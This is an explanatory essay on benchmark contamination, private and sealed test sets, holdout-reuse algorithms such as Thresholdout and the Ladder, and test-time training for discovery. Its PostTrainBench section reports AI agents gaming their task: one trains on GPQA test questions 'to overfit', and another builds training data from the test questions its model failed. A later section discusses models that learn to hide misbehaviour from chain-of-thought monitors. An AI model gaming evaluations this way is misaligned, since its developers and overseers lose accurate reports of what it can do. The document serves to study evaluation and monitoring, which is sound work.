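Deng and colleagues attribute the 5.5-point gap between the public and commercial scores to the greater complexity of commercial code, and the gap is only about twice its standard error. It is therefore not a measure of contamination. A gap that grew as newer models improved on the public tasks would be better evidence of contamination, if the same models attempted both parts.

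ARC Prize keeps its unpublished tasks at two levels of secrecy. It sends the semi-private tasks to the servers of companies whose models it tests, and gives the private tasks only to a few trusted parties for use in its competition. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize deliberately gave the unpublished environments game mechanics that the public ones mostly lack, so practice on the public set should help less than it would if the public and unpublished sets were alike.

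ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores to look for overfitting. The gap widens if developers overfit the public tasks and narrows if the semi-private tasks leak, so the two problems can hide each other. The gap also narrows when a model scores close to 100 per cent on both sets.

Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that icecuber, an old competition winner, scored 39 per cent on the public tasks and 17 per cent on the semi-private ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, also scored lower on the semi-private tasks, falling from 9 to 5 per cent. ARC Prize now says that the public tasks in this first version were easier, so icecuber's drop may partly reflect difficulty rather than overfitting.

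Even a benchmark's designers can misjudge the relative difficulty of its test sets. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public environments as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. When verifying submissions, ARC Prize accepts score gaps of up to 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, compared with 3 points for ARC-AGI-2.

### Limits of secrecy

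An evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the questions, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. For a grid puzzle, the server receives the question and the model's answer but not the correct solution. For an interactive game, it also receives the result of every move, so a log would show which actions completed a level.

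Strict secrecy can change a test or prevent it altogether. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. For Land, the rule against retaining data lowered the solver's accuracy and contributed to a cost of $38.99 per task, compared with $19.69 on the public set.

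A funder may also have access to private questions. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and can see all the statements, as well as the solutions to all but a holdout of 50. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only after announcing the benchmark in November 2024.

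According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of FrontierMath's problems and solutions before it announced o3's results. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking it. But outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out using them to choose between checkpoints.

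In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the holdout inadequate because OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding the solutions does make RLVR harder, because the verifier has no stored answer to compare against. A developer could still pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or reward the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, as Shao and colleagues did. However, the majority answer would usually be wrong on problems that the model rarely solves.

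Keeping test problems private also makes their errors harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public, so outsiders can do little to find errors in the rest. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark.

Outsiders could audit the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published them. The 858 held-out tasks mirror the public ones and may have similar faults, but only people with access can check.

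### A new type of task

When a benchmark introduces a new type of task, developers have had no chance to practise it or train against its verifier. ARC-AGI-3 did this by replacing grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Its designers tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that people could solve. The score falls steeply with wasted moves. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets 1 per cent for that level.

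Secret test games offer less protection as soon as developers know the format. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls preparing for particular games task-specific overfitting, and the benchmark's designers demonstrated it with a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for this type of game in general, for example by training on thousands of imitations. Secrecy prevents replaying moves but not training on imitations.

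The designers also showed three of the public games to researchers they had hired to build harnesses, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. This is a reason to check large improvements on many different games, because a harness designed for some may not help on the rest.

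Scores on the semi-private games soon rose. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 later set a record of 30.2 per cent, up from 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, but Anthropic has not explained the gain.

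Guanghan Ning compared Opus 5 with other models on Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games.

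Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The uneven improvement makes targeted practice plausible, but results from one other benchmark aren't enough to tell whether the cause was practice or better reasoning.

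### The same questions, marked differently

An evaluator can keep the questions and replace the verifier. The second verifier can catch wrong answers that the first one accepted, as the stricter tests did in Zhang's MBPP experiment. This method does not protect against memorised answers, because the second verifier should also accept a correct answer recalled from memory.

The second grader has to stay out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy it too. It also can't catch errors that it shares with the first grader, such as a faulty answer key.

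A human reviewer can look at more than the final result. A program that replays recorded moves wins every public ARC-AGI-3 game under the game's own rules, but a reviewer who knew how the program chose its moves would see that it had not worked out any of those moves itself. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces to understand how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had played. This kind of review takes time, so it suits a sample of attempts better than a complete benchmark.

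Marking rules can also change what a score measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, an evaluation company, scored Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18 per cent, which placed second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56 per cent, which placed 94th. Both scores are valid, but only the second measures Fable 5 on its own.

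### Which overlaps does each method block?

The table shows how well each kind of test protects against the four kinds of overlap if its makers use only one method.

| Kind of test | Same questions | Reworded questions | Same verifier or templates | Same environment leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Yes, if developers respect it | No | No | No |
| Questions newer than the model | Yes, until later training | Mostly, unless the authors reuse old problems | No | No |
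| Generated questions | Yes, with enough variety | Mostly | No | No |
| Private questions | Yes, while they stay secret | Partly, since similar public questions may exist | No, if a public set shares them | Only if the solutions are also out of reach |
| New type of task | Yes | Yes | Yes, until developers practise it | Only if the environment is also new and sealed |
| Same questions, new grader | No | No | Catches tricks that fool the old verifier | Only if someone checks how the model got its answers |

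Test makers can combine these methods. A test that uses private questions written after training ends, runs in a sealed environment and has a separate grader would protect against much more than any one method alone. It would still not measure ability on tasks unlike those in the test.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful longer?

If private questions mainly prevent memorisation, private benchmarks might be expected to distinguish between models for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, found no such advantage in a comparison of 60 text benchmarks. They define saturation as the point at which the best models can no longer be told apart reliably and their scores are close to the highest yet observed. Their index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the standard error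 of the difference between them:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation = e^(−R²)

An index close to 1 means the top scores are very close together relative to their uncertainty. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues estimate a standard error of 3.4 points, which gives R ≈ 0.30 and an index of 0.92. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

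That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, which they would classify as low. They report that using the full number keeps the benchmarks in a similar order but leaves only 18.3 per cent of them in the same category. They also found less saturation in larger benchmarks partly because the formula gives a smaller standard error when there are more questions.

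The comparison between public and private benchmarks is even weaker because only four of the 60 were private. If about half of private benchmarks are saturated, an estimate from four of them has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the study would probably miss the effect even if privacy halved the rate of saturation. Templated benchmarks, the closest category to generated ones, also did not differ significantly from the others (p = 0.10), but there were only 14 of them. The study used one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it did not measure how quickly benchmarks became saturated.

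The evidence about age is also mixed. Saturation affected 42.9 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Age was a more consistent predictor in a model that included other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimisation against the same test push scores together, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

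Saturation alone shows neither leakage nor ordinary progress. Models that get better at a type of task will eventually approach the maximum score even if no questions have leaked. Models can also cluster well below the maximum. LiveBench, which regularly updates its questions to limit contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 although its leading scores were around 79 per cent. Leakage can even reduce saturation when some models exploit it more than others, as with the coding agents that Jain tested.

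An evaluator needs a twin test to find out which explanation is right. If scores stay as high on the twin test, with a separate grader, and in a sealed environment, ordinary progress becomes the better explanation. A private benchmark on which every leading model scores 98 per cent may therefore be measuring their ability correctly, even though it can no longer rank them.

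## How often may a held-out test be used before it stops being held out?

Developers can make a held-out test unreliable without training on it if they use its scores to choose checkpoints, adjust the mixture of training data or judge repairs to the training verifier. The test can stay reliable through many uses if nobody acts on the results, but it can quickly become unreliable if each new model builds on the winner of the last comparison.

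Consider a model that can correctly answer 50 per cent of all possible questions and scores 50 per cent on a 500-question test. A developer makes variants with the same overall accuracy. Each variant answers a random fifth of the test questions again, with a 50 per cent chance of getting each right, and repeats its parent's answers to the rest. If the developer tests 200 variants of the original model and keeps the best, its score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the developer instead works in 20 rounds, testing ten variants of the latest winner each time, the final score will be about 10 points too high. Both methods use 200 evaluations, but in the second, lucky gains from each round add to those kept from earlier rounds.

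The example is pessimistic because real changes often improve a model, and the Kaggle competitions showed far less inflation. Two algorithms from 2015 aim to keep the error small even in the worst case by limiting what a developer learns from the test.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reasoned that a developer needs the held-out set only when the training score is misleading. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out questions. It has a threshold T, a noise scale and a budget B. For each model that the developer submits, it does the following:

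1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

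The noise ensures that no single held-out question has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. The developer therefore learns almost nothing about individual questions and can't fit a model to them.

The guarantee covers m models, each of which the developer may choose after seeing all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until the budget runs out, provided that the number of held-out questions is at least of the order of

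(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of models appears only inside logarithms, so a developer can test very many of them as long as few overfit.

To demonstrate the danger, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50 per cent. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them in a vote. The ordinary held-out score was over 63 per cent. Thresholdout, with T set to 4 points, prevented this overfitting, although its answers could still be off by up to 4 points. When they made 20 attributes slightly informative, the same procedure still found a good classifier.

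### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where only the best score so far has to be accurate. The organiser chooses a step size η and handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the test set.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

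An entrant therefore can't exploit small fluctuations. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η new records, and the feedback from even a long competition fits into a short description. After k submissions on n questions, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary leaderboard scores, it can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log(k)/n).

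One version of the Ladder needs no chosen step size. A submission must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the two. If two models differ in correctness on 10 per cent of 500 questions, the required improvement is about 1.4 points. Blum and Hardt attacked this version and an ordinary leaderboard on a test with 4,000 labels, using random submissions and a majority vote. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within normal chance variation. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition using the Ladder, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed.

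The Ladder is weaker against an entrant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### A small run

The table shows five successive models run through both algorithms, with made-up scores in per cent. Thresholdout has a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 2, and the Ladder has a step size of 2 points. The developer sees the training scores and the algorithms' answers but not the held-out scores.

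| Model | Training score | Held-out score | Threshold with noise | Thresholdout's answer | Ladder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 4.3 | 52.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 3.7 | 57.0 | 54 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 55.6 | 4.1 | 56.1 | 54 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 3.8 | 54.9 | 54 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 58.8 | – | No answer | 58 |

Thresholdout returns the training score for the first two models because the gaps between their training and held-out scores are small. The next two gaps exceed the threshold, so it returns noisy held-out scores and uses up its budget. The Ladder does not publish the third model's 1-point gain but does publish the fifth model's clear improvement.

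The run also shows why Thresholdout suits RLVR poorly. Training can push the reward far above the held-out score, and then every query uses up budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from elsewhere, so a development set could supply it instead of the training set.

The guarantees also require far more questions than most benchmarks have. For 100 models, a tolerance of 5 points, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of 10, the condition in the Thresholdout proof requires about 55 million held-out questions. The Ladder's bound requires about 283,000 for the same tolerance and confidence, even with the best step size. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less strict ones in their experiment. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a more explicit error bound for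 Thresholdout, but that bound is never smaller than T/√β, which is about 18 points for a threshold of 4 points and 95 per cent confidence.

Neither algorithm therefore gives a useful guarantee to a language-model laboratory with a 500-question benchmark. An algorithm also can't protect questions that the laboratory can run directly on its own computers. A developer can still follow the Ladder's basic rule by ignoring improvements too small to distinguish from chance.

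### How open model projects separate their tests

Some open projects use a simpler method, making decisions with one group of benchmarks and setting another aside. *Tülu 3* matched its development and unseen suites by skill so the team could see how far its choices of data, algorithms and settings had overfitted the development benchmarks. Safety was the only skill without an unseen evaluation, so the team could not check in this way whether its safety results depended on the tests used during development.

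*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with a fully auditable training run, also divides its results into development benchmarks and held-out evaluations. "Held-out" here means that the team didn't use those evaluations to make development decisions. The group includes GSM8K, a public benchmark, so the pretraining data may still have contained some of the test questions.

Written rules help only if a team follows them or admits when it hasn't. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that before its pilot runs the team fixed a rule for choosing a checkpoint. The rule required, among other things, a translation score close to that of an earlier checkpoint and no failures on certain questions about the model's identity. No checkpoint qualified, so the team waived one identity question and chose the checkpoint from step 700. The team had also planned 200 sealed prompts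 but used 100, and it released the model although the model met the sealed test's criterion against only one of two competitors. The paper lists these departures and states that the development results are not independent tests, so readers can judge how much the exceptions matter.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of when a language model can stop computing early, uses a stricter design. It uses 20,250 questions for all development choices and keeps 8,517 others sealed. Another 5,870 questions had already been exposed, so it uses them only for a separately reported estimate. The study contains no claims about two benchmarks because they had no fresh questions left.

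### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

Developers can select models for a high leaderboard score even when the questions change every day. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the one they preferred. It identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

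Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much chance alone could affect the score. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The reported margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097 in the same study, and some of that difference may have been real. The paper's simulated estimates of the gain are hard to use because they conflict: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

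Private testing also gave companies more data to train on. Singh and colleagues collected 19.4 per cent of prompts with three variants on the site, compared with 5.9 per cent with one. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Models can therefore gain an advantage on a leaderboard by training on its users' habits, even when the prompts are new.

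Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to a fixed number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. The organisers could also remove the part of the gain that is due to chance by counting only votes cast after a company has chosen its model.

### Agents that tune a model to a known test

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of training, testing and revising without a person. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on that benchmark as far as they could. The rules forbade training on test data, but the agents could query the benchmark through an evaluation script as often as time allowed. The judge that looked for cheating had instructions to let agents view the questions.

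Even an agent that follows these rules uses the benchmark as a development set. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tested its model on 150 HumanEval problems, and the model scored 28.7 per cent. After more training, the score was 37.3 per cent. Claude had filtered copies of the test problems out of the training data, and much of the gain may be real. But on a small test such as AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, selecting the best model can by itself raise the reported score substantially. If five independent models each had a 5 per cent chance of solving each question, the best score among them would average about 10 per cent.

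Other agents broke the rules. The judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents, 12 of them in the 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a GPQA set and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code about repeating the data "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 also checked which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training examples for those failures. This can work without any test question appearing in the training data, so a search for copied text could miss it.

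Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the base model's score, but they acknowledge that their judge could flag some runs wrongly and miss others it should have flagged. A stronger design would let agents query a development set but give them no access to the final questions.

Researchers now also develop agents to raise PostTrainBench scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results by adding structure to the agent's workflow, and also trains agents on similar tasks. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol brought one base model to an average of 36.5 per cent, compared with 44.8 for the official version. On function calling, the agent's model scored 93.5 and the official version 84.0. Selection can now happen both when an agent chooses a model and when researchers choose an agent.

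### A protocol for a small team

A team with a few hundred or a few thousand tasks can keep a usable test set by following these steps:

1. Before the first training run, group the tasks by source, such as a software project, a competition or a question template. Assign whole groups to the training, development or sealed set, and store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it.
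2. Search the training data for copies and rewordings of development and sealed tasks. Plant some known copies first to check that the search finds them.
3. Train using verifier results from the training set only. Look for verifier faults in training and development attempts, never in sealed ones.
4. Write down a rule for choosing the checkpoint, then choose it on the development set.
5. Freeze the weights, prompts, tools, grader, sampling settings and planned analysis.
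6. Open the sealed set once. Run the final model and the baseline together, and report both scores whatever they are.
7. Log every access, including who ran the test, on which model, what they saw and what they did next.
8. If a sealed result changes a decision, move the set to development and use a new sealed set for the next final report.

Splitting by source matters because searches for copied questions often fail. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared sixteen open collections of RLVR mathematics problems, about 1.67 million items, with six benchmarks. In the data reserved for checking the methods, exact matching found only 7 per cent of the confirmed overlaps. Adding a looser comparison of wording raised this to 30 per cent, but three in ten of the resulting matches were wrong. A method that used a judge to decide doubtful cases found 98.2 per cent. These rates exclude copies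 that none of Xin's searches returned as candidates.

Even a well-designed filter can have bugs, which is why planting copies is useful. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed matches to every split of its evaluation benchmarks from the data for one stage of training, but the first version of its tool failed on a reading-comprehension benchmark because of a preprocessing error.

A team without separate development and test sets can still measure the bias from choosing a checkpoint. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a check that split 100 prompts randomly into halves 200 times, each time choosing the best of eight checkpoints on one half and scoring it on the other. The scores on the second halves matched the reported ones, and in six of seven settings the checkpoint chosen most often was the one already in use. This check can't detect overfitting from earlier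 decisions that used all 100 prompts.

The sixth step needs rules for accidents. If a run crashes before anyone sees a score, the team can fix the fault and start again. If somebody finds a grading error after seeing the scores, the team should regrade the stored responses with the corrected grader and report both the original and corrected scores. Retraining the model at that point would turn the sealed set into a development set.

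### How many sealed questions are enough?

The table gives 95 per cent margins in percentage points for sealed sets of 500 and 2,000 questions, with one attempt per question. The fourth row assumes ten questions from each source and a correlation of 0.1 between results on questions from the same source.

| What the team measures | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One score near 50% | ±4.4 | ±2.2 |
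| One score near 90% | ±2.6 | ±1.3 |
| Difference between two models that differ on 10% of the same questions | ±2.8 | ±1.4 |
| One score near 50%, ten questions per source | ±6.0 | ±3.0 |
| Gap between development and sealed scores near 50%, equal set sizes | ±6.2 | ±3.1 |

The first row follows from 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n). The margin in the third row is smaller because both models answer the same questions, which is why the protocol runs the baseline alongside the final model.

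Adding questions from the same sources helps less than adding new sources. If a team has 500 questions from 50 projects and expands to 2,000 from those same projects, the margin in the fourth row falls only from 6.0 to about 4.9 points. If the 2,000 questions came from 200 projects, it would fall to 3.0.

By the same arithmetic, a second look at the sealed set inflates the reported score only slightly. If a team tests two equally good models that differ on 10 per cent of 500 questions and reports the better score, the expected overstatement is about 0.6 percentage points, or 0.3 with 2,000 questions. These figures assume that nobody used one result to design the next model. The strict limit of one opening is useful mainly because a team can follow it, and an auditor can check it in the log, without estimating how much each result influenced later work.

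### Retiring a test set

A test set is still useful after it stops being sealed. The scores of models frozen before the set was first opened remain valid, and the set can serve as a development set for later models. The team can also publish it so outsiders can check it for wrong answers and faulty graders. If the team later trains on the questions, it needs another development set as well.

A team that expects several releases can divide its sealed questions in advance. Four blocks of 500 allow four independent final tests, each with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. A single block of 2,000 halves that margin but allows only one test. Separate blocks make sense when the team expects large improvements between releases, but a close comparison between two models may justify using all 2,000 questions at once. Each block should draw on different sources, or the first result may reveal too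 much about the next block.

### Keeping a safety signal out of the reward

A signal used to detect misbehaviour needs the same separation. Many reasoning models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a monitor can check for signs of reward hacking. If a grader that sets the reward also reads this reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking thoughts while continuing to misbehave. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Because the exposure was accidental, developers need more than a policy against it. They should remove the reasoning before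 a response reaches any reward grader, and test automatically that none gets through.

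## When is it legitimate to train on the task that is reported?

Developers need a sealed test set to claim that a model can solve problems it hasn't seen. If they claim only that it has solved one particular problem, it doesn't matter how often the model practised on that problem. A model that made a million attempts at the perfect-power question before answering 7 has still given the right answer, as anyone can confirm by listing the divisors of 24. But its success is no longer evidence that it could answer the same question about 3^36.

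Training on the reported task is legitimate when the claim is only that the system solved that particular problem, provided that somebody checks the solution independently. It undermines any claim that the system can solve problems of that kind. The check must be independent because a long search against a faulty verifier tends to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. For mathematical discoveries made with AI, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* similarly requires that either a computer confirms a proof of correctness or an expert certifies the result.

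### Searching for a new result

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions to a single problem. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores solutions. Language models propose changes to the program, the function scores each new version, and a database keeps promising versions for later prompts. The models' weights stay fixed, but the search still optimises the score on the reported problem.

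AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. The textbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for 4×4 matrices.

Checking this method is much easier than finding it. The method is correct if its 48 products combine into the right formula for every entry of the result, and checking that means comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. Novikov and colleagues published the method, and they rounded the numbers in each candidate to integers or half-integers, so the comparison is exact.

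Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted the algorithm into a version that uses only rational coefficients, so it works without complex numbers. They also note that a similar result had already been announced. Even when a scoring function has shown that a method is correct, establishing that it is new requires a search of the literature.

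Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, go further and train the model's weights on the one problem they want to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs 50 training steps with 512 rollouts each, often starting from good earlier solutions, and returns the best solution found. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but here only the best attempt matters. They therefore maximise

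log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward and E is the average over rollouts. The larger β is, the more the best rollouts dominate. The trained model can be poor on average, since nobody will use it for anything else.

One of their results improves a bound in a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce each difference once, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce −2 twice. For large n, the minimum count is about c × n, and nobody knows c exactly. The best human upper bound on c was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924 and TTT-Discover to 0.380876.

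The evidence for the new bound is a function with 600 steps that describes how densely A fills the range. To check it, a mathematician confirms that the function meets the problem's constraints, then computes the overlap at a finite set of points determined by the width of the steps. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the result, calls this check straightforward. The 25,600 rollouts spent on the problem do not affect whether the bound is valid.

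They do matter for a claim about the method. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew 25,600 independent solutions from the same model without training it, and the best gave a bound of 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's. Training improved the record but was not necessary to break it. In a contest to write fast code for graphics processors, ordinary reinforcement learning on the single task produced code that ran in 5,329 microseconds, barely faster than the 5,352 from independent sampling. Reusing earlier solutions without training cut the time to 2,061 microseconds, and the full method cut it to 1,203.

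### Solutions that have to work on new inputs

A bound needs no further testing once somebody has checked it, but a program usually has to run on inputs that the search never used. Showing that a program works well therefore requires testing it on held-out inputs, even if nobody claims that the model can write other programs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues rewarded programs for their scores on locally generated cases for a past AtCoder programming contest, then submitted the best program to the contest's private tests. It scored 567,062, just above the best human score of 566,997. They also used one dataset to optimise a program that removes noise from gene-expression data, and reported its results on two other datasets. It scored 0.71 and 0.73, while the best existing method scored 0.64 on both. They warn that a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee biological validity, so a transfer gap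 may remain. The organisers of the graphics-processor contest also warn that the winning code's low-precision arithmetic, which the rules allowed, could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

The same distinction arises within mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, it looks for one good construction, such as a packing of 11 shapes. In generalizer mode, it writes a program that should work for every size n, and the researchers score the program on a range of sizes. Success on those sizes doesn't prove that the program works for every n. For one problem, a second AI system derived a proof for the general construction, and a third formalised it in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

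A report on a new result should publish the solution and the code that checks it, and name the previous best result. If it also recommends the method, it should list every problem attempted, the computing budget, and what the untrained model achieves with the same budget. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do most of this. By a count of their results, they beat the best known solution in six of nine problems, matched it in one and fell short of it in two. Novikov and colleagues matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it in about 20 per cent. Both groups chose problems that suited automatic scoring, so their results do not give a success rate for open problems in general.

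Later variants of TTT-Discover change less of the model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that guides a larger frozen one, and *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps all the weights fixed and stores experience in an external memory. Even with frozen weights, the result doesn't support a claim about the model's capability, because a memory filled while working on a problem can also contain its solution.

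### Learning from unlabelled test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train on a benchmark's test questions without using the stored answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the provisional correct answer.
3. Responses that agree with it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
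4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the 64 responses.
5. The process repeats over the whole test set, with new votes each time.

They then test the model on the same questions. The table shows pass@1, in per cent, before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 | 26.9 → 46.7 |
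| AMC | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 57.8 → 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The majority vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues suggest that training still works partly because the model's wrong answers differ from one another, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it and correctly receive a reward of 0.

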